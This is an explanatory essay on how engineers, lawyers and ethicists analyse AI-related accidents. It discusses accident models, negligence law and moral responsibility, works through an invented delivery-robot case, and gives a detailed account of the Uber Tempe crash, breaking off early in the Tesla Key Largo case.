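# How engineers, lawyers and ethicists explain the same AI failures

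## Three ways to explain a failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, contributes to it or nearly does. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a coding program deleting a company's database. After a serious incident, engineers want to know how it happened and what change would have prevented it (causal analysis). Lawyers want to know who broke a duty or is otherwise liable, and what remedy follows (legal analysis). Ethicists want to know who is answerable, who was wronged and whether the activity was justified in the first place (moral analysis). All three groups may work from the same logs and witnesses and still give different explanations, usually because their different aims lead them to end their inquiries at different points, not because anyone has the facts wrong.

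| | Causal analysis | Legal analysis | Moral analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did this come about, and what would have stopped it? | Who broke a duty or is otherwise liable? | Who must answer for it, whom did they wrong, and was the activity justified? |
| Evidence | Logs, tests, design documents, interviews | Documents, testimony, expert opinion, industry standards | What people knew and could have done, weighed against moral principles |
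| Stopping point | A condition that somebody can change | A defendant who meets every element of a claim, or the lack of one | Someone with enough control and knowledge, or the lack of anyone |
| Product | A design change | A judgment and a remedy | A verdict on conduct |

In practice each profession is divided over almost every one of these entries.

### Engineers: from root cause to failed control

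An investigator who works backwards from an accident soon finds a person who did something wrong, and may stop there. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called this the person approach. Its followers attribute accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness in the people closest to the harm, and they respond with retraining, discipline, more written procedures and the threat of litigation. Reason, who was writing for doctors, conceded that blaming a person is emotionally satisfying and suits managers who would like to keep the institution out of it. But the same circumstances provoke similar errors in whoever is on duty, so removing one person leaves the conditions for the next error unchanged.

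Under the system approach, which Reason preferred, investigators assume that people err and ask why the defences let the error through. A hazardous technology has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and procedures. Reason compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which designers, builders and managers create and which may lie dormant for years. Reason wanted organisations to concentrate on latent conditions because they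 can find and fix those before an accident, whereas the form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She argued that a chain of events has no natural first link, since an investigator can always add an earlier one. The "root cause" is therefore wherever the investigator decided to stop, and an investigator who wants to blame someone will stop at a person. Her example is the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the symbol for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson listed seven explanations of the link between them, including a pilot who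 did not check the new course, a chart whose identifier for Rozo did not match the computer's, training that left out duplicate identifiers, and the absence of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may reflect the investigator more than the crash. Jens Rasmussen had already noted in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (1991) that the rule for where to stop has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones.

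Her other objection applies directly to software. At a chemical reactor in England, the programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water was beginning to rise, when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. No component had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

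Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe when a structure of controllers keeps it within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a vessel. A controller may be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator. It issues commands based on a model of the process it controls and updates that model from feedback. Explaining an accident means finding out why this structure failed. Perhaps nobody had set the constraint, or the operator was wrong about the state of the plant because the feedback never arrived. More recently, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson sorted causes into three levels. The lowest level is the events themselves. The middle level is the conditions that led directly to the events, such as a bad valve design. The top level is the systemic reasons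 those conditions existed, such as production pressure or poor learning from earlier incidents. She argues that working on the top level is most effective because the same weaknesses contribute to many different accidents.

Not all engineers accept this. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classifies both the Swiss cheese model and the domino model of the 1930s as chain-of-events models, the kind Leveson wants to leave behind. It also warns that a model's assumptions shape the results of any investigation that uses it. Leveson has also disagreed with Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts his "Safety-II" approach with what he considers current practice, "Safety-I". In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replied that his description of current practice bears "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

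Software companies usually report their causal analysis in a postmortem, a written account, typically by the organisation involved, of what failed and what it will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a guide for the engineers who keep the company's services running, calls for one after events such as data loss or a long outage, and says it should cover the impact, the causes and the follow-up actions. Google wants postmortems to be blameless because people who fear punishment hide problems. The writer looks for contributing factors (conditions that made the incident possible, more likely or worse without being its only cause) and assumes that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". Whether this prevents repeat incidents is an empirical question. Because the writer assumes good intentions, a blameless postmortem has no place to record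 that somebody was reckless. Reason's ideal, a "just culture", is less absolute, since it depends on a shared understanding of where blameless conduct ends and blameworthy conduct begins.

### Lawyers: duty, cause and fault

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an injured person usually sues in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and the usual remedy is money. The most common claim is negligence. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists its four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care; the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in the same function; the breach caused the harm; and the harm lay within the scope of the duty. If any element is missing, the claim fails, however bad the conduct looks on the others.

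*A Diagramatic Approach to Causation*, a comment in the McGill Law Journal, separates causation in fact from causation in law. To establish causation in fact, courts ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. This test counts far too many things as causes, including the pilot's birth as a cause of the crash. It also occasionally misses causes. If two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together, neither is a but-for cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that handles such cases by defining a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm.

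The law narrows the but-for causes of a harm to proximate causes, which it treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. Judges have long disagreed about how close that is. In a ship-fire case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, people unloading cargo negligently knocked down some planks, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour. The court held the negligent party liable for the fire, although it was an unexpected result, because the negligent act had directly caused it. English law now relies on foreseeability instead. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that a business that is itself careless is liable only if the type of harm was foreseeable. A claim can therefore succeed when a foreseeable type of injury happens in an unexpected way, but it may fail when the type of injury was unforeseeable.

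Some liability does not depend on fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the torts that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, rather than its manufacture, that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Burton and colleagues doubted that the Act, as it stood in 2019, would cover many harms from machine learning. Software without a physical medium might not count as a product. A manufacturer also had a defence if the defect arose after sale or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

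When several parties contribute to one harm, many courts divide the blame among them by percentage, a practice called comparative fault. Courts can't derive these percentages from an engineer's list of contributing factors alone.

Criminal liability is harder to prove than civil liability. The state brings the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant need only show that their case is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must normally also prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, although some regulatory offences require none of these. Carelessness that would make a company liable for damages is therefore usually not a crime, and in England a careless killing is manslaughter only if the breach of duty was gross.

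Much of the evidence in these proceedings comes from engineering documents. Developers of safety-critical systems write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers write the safety case to find risks in advance, and lawyers examine it after an accident to find where it failed to address the risk. Someone who can show they followed good practice has a strong answer to a charge of negligence. But Ryan and colleagues found little consensus on what good practice is for machine learning, so a court has less to judge conduct against.

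### Ethicists: control, knowledge and blame

Moral analysis starts from two conditions that philosophers trace back to Aristotle. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had relevant control over what they did (the control condition) and knew enough about the act and its likely consequences (the epistemic condition). Burton and colleagues add that a person is still responsible if their ignorance was negligent, meaning that they should have checked and did not.

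A person who meets both conditions is answerable for an outcome, but not necessarily to blame for it. Porter and colleagues distinguish attributability from accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen it, and it is then fair to ask for their reasons. They are accountable, and deserve resentment or demands for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life is answerable for the loss of the leg but can justify it.

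Ethicists, like lawyers, consider who knew what, but those facts do not settle what anyone ought to have done. To work that out, Burton and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method they take from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases, such as whether an automated car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, with their principles and their beliefs about the world. They then revise any of these until they all fit together. Burton and colleagues propose the method for design teams to use before anything has gone wrong. It also suits the question of whether anyone should have built the system or used it in this way, which a negligence trial addresses only indirectly.

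Ethicists, too, agree on conclusions more often than on reasons. Most hold that present AI systems cannot be morally responsible. Some say this is because the systems lack consciousness or sentience, others because they lack understanding. Porter and colleagues argue instead that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. The difference matters because technical progress could more easily undermine an argument from lack of understanding than one from lack of sentience. Ethicists disagree in a similar way about companies. Most philosophers accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but Porter and colleagues think this responsibility ultimately reduces to that of the people inside them, though they acknowledge that collective decisions complicate this view.

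### What "responsible" can mean

When an engineer calls a sensor responsible for a crash and a lawyer calls its maker responsible, they may not be disagreeing. Porter and colleagues designed their scheme to reveal such cases. It requires speakers to specify every part of the claim "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor is an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence is a decision, action or omission by a human or machine, or a consequence such as an injury. "Is responsible for" has four senses, which Porter and colleagues adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

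| Sense | Meaning | Can an AI system bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O, perhaps one among many | Yes |
| Role | A's position brings tasks, legal duties or moral duties concerning O | Tasks only |
| Liability | A is liable to legal sanction for O | No |
| Moral | A is answerable for O, and may deserve blame | No |

Role-responsibility is forward-looking, and Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning it well. The task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a human to take over a self-driving car in an instant, for example, means assigning a role that nobody can perform.

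On their account, causal responsibility is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. NHS England advised investigators of harm to patients not to use the word "cause" at all, because people associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think such worries can go too far, because an investigator can name a cause freely if everyone understands how much more it takes to establish fault. The claim about liability is too broad, though, since causation is necessary for negligence but not for every form of liability. Ryan and colleagues observe that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as an employer can be for a driver.

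Burton and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, had earlier examined what each field lacks once a machine makes decisions. Engineers lack a complete specification. A city street holds more situations than anyone can write down, which leaves a semantic gap between what designers intend and what they specify. If they use machine learning instead, they have to show that the learned behaviour matches their intention, which is just as hard. In ethics, the conditions for blame are missing because no human had enough control or knowledge, and this is called the responsibility gap. In law, the victim has no claim for compensation and bears the loss. Burton and colleagues trace all three problems to an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

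Their argument about liability is the most exact. If an employee carelessly injures a passer-by, the passer-by can sue the employee, and can also sue the employer without showing that the employer was careless. But an autonomous system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which the employer would be liable. A passer-by injured by one must instead prove that the employer was itself at fault, or that the manufacturer was careless or sold a defective product, all of which are harder. Replacing the employee with the system therefore reduces the employer's liability at the victim's expense, which gives the employer a reason to switch even if the system is more dangerous. The UK Parliament had already dealt with this problem for automated cars in 2018 by making insurers liable. For everything else, Burton and colleagues proposed a statute that would treat the system as a person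 only to make its user liable. They opposed full legal personhood, and argued that stronger claims against manufacturers would not change the user's incentive.

### A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian

An invented case shows how the procedures work. It is based on a ship collision that Porter and colleagues made up, in which a crewless vessel with salt on its camera lenses fails to identify another ship.

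A grocery chain runs delivery robots on pavements. One wet evening a robot hits a pedestrian who has crouched to tie a shoelace, and the pedestrian breaks a wrist. The robot's camera is muddy because a manager has cut lens cleaning from once a day, as the manual requires, to once a week. The software cannot identify the crouching figure, and its rule in such cases is to slow the robot down but keep it moving. The manufacturer introduced that rule in an online update after complaints that robots were stopping for every windblown bag and blocking wheelchair users. A remote supervisor, watching twelve robots and steering another one across a road, gets an alert two seconds before the impact. In later tests, the robot hits a dummy every time with a muddy lens and in six trials out of ten with a clean one.

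An engineer of Leveson's school begins with the constraint the robot broke, which is that it must not move into a space occupied by an unidentified object. Nobody had set that constraint, and the software did what its designers intended, as it did at the English reactor. The engineer then moves up a level and asks why a manager could change the cleaning schedule without a safety review, whether reports of near misses reached the designers or only customer service, and who decided on twelve robots per supervisor. The recommendations might include a rule to stop and sound a warning, a lens check before each trip, and fewer robots per supervisor. The engineer doesn't need to rank these or choose among them. Cleaning the lenses is worth doing because it would prevent four in ten collisions of this kind.

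The same figure may defeat the pedestrian's negligence claim over the cleaning. The chain had a duty to maintain its robots and breached it by ignoring the manual, and a broken wrist is a foreseeable result. But the claimant has to show that a clean lens would more likely than not have prevented this collision, and the tests put the chance at 40 per cent. The claim therefore probably fails, leaving no liability for the contributing factor that is easiest to fix. The lawyer could instead claim against the manufacturer for a design defect. That claim looks promising, since people are surely entitled to expect that a delivery robot will not run into them while they tie their shoes. But the manufacturer can reply that the rule arrived by an online update after the sale, and this reply has some force on Burton and colleagues' reading of the 1987 Act. If a human courier had carelessly caused the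 same injury, the chain would have been vicariously liable. Prosecution is unlikely because nobody meant harm or was plainly reckless, although Ryan and colleagues note that British health and safety law does carry criminal sanctions for organisational failures.

The ethicist finds that the supervisor did not meet the control condition, since two seconds in the middle of another task left no real chance to act. Most observers would look first at the supervisor, the one human who was watching. But blaming the supervisor would make them what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The verdict depends on details such as whether the supervisor had a horn button within reach. If they had one and did not press it, that omission needs its own explanation.

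The manager is a harder case because the injury and the risk have to be judged separately. If the dirty lens probably made no difference, the manager may not be responsible for the broken wrist, but is still answerable for exposing every pedestrian on the route to a higher risk, and is blameworthy for that if the only reason was to save money. The designers are answerable for the rule that kept the robot moving. They had a legitimate reason for it, since a stationary robot can trap a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement. Whether that reason is good enough depends on whether they considered people close to the ground, including small children, and tested for that case.

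Another question is whether the robots should be on the pavement at all. Pedestrians bear the risk without having been asked, while the chain's customers get the convenience. A court will not consider that question in a claim over one injured wrist, and people whom the robots narrowly missed would ordinarily have no claim for damages. James Reason would want every near miss recorded, because each offers a lesson without an injury. The ethicist may conclude that the chain wronged the people it nearly hurt as well as the person it injured.

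## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death in a crash with an autonomous test vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. As with the invented delivery robot, the software could not identify a person in its path, and a design rule kept the vehicle moving. The important difference is that Vasquez, unlike the robot's supervisor, had time to act.

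### The last six seconds

The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its investigators had the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the driver. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet away.

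| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (about) | Not yet detected | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car comes out of a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
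| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 (about) | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
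| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The car had slowed slightly by then only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. Its designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking, so it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.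 Uber's driver training did cover jaywalkers, and its drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as anything that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or an equally abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the software waited one second while it checked for a false alarm and the driver had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had wanted to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. The NTSB accepted that a pause might be reasonable in experimental software, but criticised Uber for combining it with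 a design that would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those figures assume perfect sensors and come from the company that sold the system. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

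The video shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put a phone there before setting off. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers log unusual events, but its records show no input from her at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

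### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB gave as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because "she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
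- Uber's "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"
- "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk"
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing"

The National Transportation Safety Board attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in that role. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, so somebody could have asked long before the crash how the software would respond to a person crossing between junctions.

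Uber also did little to monitor its drivers. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

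Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. It gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, since a monitor who has seen nothing go wrong stops expecting it to. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, in aviation and on ships. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made the notes easier. The change allowed Uber to run more cars. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought that Uber's managers had become complacent in the same way as their driver, deciding they could do without the second person because testing was going well.

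The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly suggested impairment, and Arizona law required her to give way to traffic. Signs told pedestrians not to cross there, but a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path to the spot where she crossed. The NTSB described the pattern but did not list it as a factor. Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing automated cars. Under the governor's 2015 order, a company could test one as long as somebody, inside it or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. Uber submitted no application or safety plan because the state did not ask for either.

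The ranking of these factors is open to dispute. An analysis on the website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB explained at length how badly people supervise self-driving cars, then contradicted itself by naming the supervisor's lapse as the cause. But the two findings can both be true, since an attentive driver would have prevented the crash and Uber had no good reason to expect attention to last. The driver's lapse and Uber's reliance on the driver's attention were each probably a but-for cause of the crash. The facts don't determine which to call the cause and which a contributing factor, and Leveson complained about this kind of choice in the analysis of the Cali crash. The NTSB's recommendations better show how it thought such crashes could be prevented. It made six, addressed to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and the association of state motor vehicle officials, and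 none of them asked drivers to pay more attention. The NTSB also disclaims any role in assigning blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of suits for damages.

### One conviction

The prosecutors of Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to another county. That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The one-page letter gives no reasons for this finding. Because the finding removed the conflict of interest, Polk sent the case back to Maricopa with advice to get an expert opinion on what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Polk thought the available video probably misrepresented the events. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggested.

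Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed it. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so the state did not have to prove that she caused Herzberg's death.

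Her lawyers asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. They said that once the company had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". They also gave a different account of the phones, saying she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In 2018 she had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her bag and the company phone was on the seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial court decided which account was right. If the defence was right, she was still not watching the road, but she was looking at messages from work, and Uber would bear more of the blame.

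Uber also settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Ryan and colleagues note that the company preferred to call the case "resolved" and did not admit liability. They regret the settlement as a missed chance to test who pays when an AI system contributes to a death. It also meant that no jury divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez.

Polk gave no reasons, so any explanation of why Vasquez was the only defendant is an inference. A difference in legal duties is a more plausible explanation than causation, because the NTSB's evidence implicates Uber's design at least as clearly as it implicates the driver. Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video and requires them to take due care to avoid pedestrians, and Uber's own rules made phone use a ground for dismissal. In their table of the accident findings, Ryan and colleagues recorded a legal duty for the driver, but for Uber's limited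 risk analysis, disabled brakes and poor safety culture they recorded established good practice and no known legal duty. Federal standards did not require emergency braking on cars, so Uber broke none of them by switching it off. Arizona's light regulation thus made the crash more likely and left a prosecutor with fewer rules that Uber could have broken.

Prosecutors also have to prove a state of mind. Even for negligent homicide, which requires no intent, they must show a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Vasquez made her choice alone and on camera. At Uber, some people designed the one-second pause, others turned off the Volvo's automatic braking or removed the second driver, and the public record does not name them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard,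 even in principle, to say who is responsible. American prosecutors can charge a company, but they generally have to show that particular people acting for the company committed the offence. Polk's decision does not mean that Uber took reasonable care. The civil case could have addressed that question, but Uber settled.

### The moral crumple zone

Many writers on AI and responsibility see Vasquez's conviction as an example of a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) bases the term on the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

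The idea grew out of Elish's research with Tim Hwang on twentieth-century lawsuits over autopilots. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does most of the flying. One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. French investigators described faults in the aircraft's feedback and the pilots' training as well as the crew's errors, but American news reports concentrated on the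 pilots.

Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes but objects to how the industry decides what counts as a malfunction. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the human part of the system can have failed. Uber's car fits this description well because it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and followed its design when it left the emergency to Vasquez.

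The other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, the facts emerged slowly, and newspapers blamed the computer. Operators are more at risk of becoming crumple zones when an accident gets immediate publicity and they were visibly in a position to act. Both were true in Tempe. Within days the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and mentioned possible charges against the driver, though none had been filed when Elish was writing.

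Ryan and colleagues use a related term from earlier work, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. Elish is mainly concerned with public perceptions and leaves theories of legal liability aside. The liability sink is more useful to engineers because they can look for one before an accident by checking which tasks a design leaves to the operator. In Ryan and colleagues' model of the Tempe crash, poor risk assessment led to poor collision detection and then a late warning, which shifted more of the risk to the driver. But they also mark the driver as blameworthy for not watching the road.

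The obvious objection is that Vasquez was responsible by the usual tests of control and knowledge. The Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft amid misleading alarms, whereas Vasquez was looking at a phone. She had accepted a job that consisted mainly of watching the road, and had passed a three-week training course for it. The prosecutor said at the hearing NHPR covered that she had "one job and one job only". She could not control how the software classified Herzberg, but she could have stopped the car. She also knew that the software was experimental and that people crossed the road between junctions.

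Automation complacency only partly answers this. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect" of complacency and concluded from its review of the research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. That would excuse her if her mind had wandered after half an hour of uneventful driving, but it is less convincing when she put the phone in place before the trip and the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. The 73 earlier trips may explain why this seemed safe to her, but she still chose to do it.

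The objection is weaker as a defence of Uber, because Vasquez's blame does not reduce anyone else's. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones despite making very few checks, so it could expect that one of its drivers would some night be looking down when the software failed. Dismissing the drivers it caught left the next one alone in the same seat, which is the weakness Reason saw in blaming individuals. Elish's phrase "limited control" describes Vasquez poorly, but her argument about where the blame stopped still holds, because the courts punished Vasquez for her share and nobody at Uber had to answer publicly for theirs.

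### What changed afterwards

Causal analysis led to the longest list of remedies, and Uber adopted most of them before the NTSB finished its report. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, took jaywalking into account, and braked in an emergency without the one-second pause, even if braking could only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time to avoid her.

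Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber's engineers had changed the frequency of their own radars and worked with Volvo on a way to rank competing brake commands. The conflict that had justified turning the braking off took them nine months at most to resolve, so they could evidently have resolved it before sending cars out. The company set up a separate safety department and began to introduce a formal safety management system, which it expected to complete by 2024. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit.

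The criminal case did not require Uber to change anything. Its lesson for other safety drivers was to watch the road, which their employers already required, and it came long after Uber had rebuilt its testing programme. A civil judgment might have done more by establishing how much care a company owes to people on the roads where it tests experimental cars.

An ethicist would have started earlier, with the decision to test this software on a public street at 45 mph, at night, with one person watching. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test and would gain nothing from it that could justify a risk Uber might have reduced cheaply. Uber's later tests in Pittsburgh, which were slower and had more safeguards, would be much easier to defend to the people who cross the road there. The ethicist would also have held that the managers who removed the second driver owed Herzberg's family an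 explanation, whether or not they had broken any law.

Governments did less. The city of Tempe replaced the misleading brick pattern with rocks and put up more signs. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, which its officials said was heavily influenced by the Tempe crash. Companies testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a single driver extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, though all six companies testing in the state did so. At the federal level, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require companies to submit safety assessments and to evaluate them. Submission had been voluntary, and only 16 companies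 had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

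## The Tesla Autopilot crash in Key Largo and its verdict

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, an inattentive driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, which owes $243 million unless an appeal court decides otherwise. No jury decided Uber's share of the fault for Elaine Herzberg's death, which also involved an inattentive driver, because the company settled.

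### The crash on Card Sound Road

Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusted the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The system only assisted the driver, who still had to watch the road. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The two sides agree on most of the events, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

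McGee was a few miles from home, approaching a T-junction on a two-lane country road that was mostly unlit. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. That suspended the cruise control's braking but left Autosteer on. The dashboard displayed a message about the suspended braking 66 seconds before the crash. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The Model S ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo.

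McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, the car covered that distance in 11 seconds.

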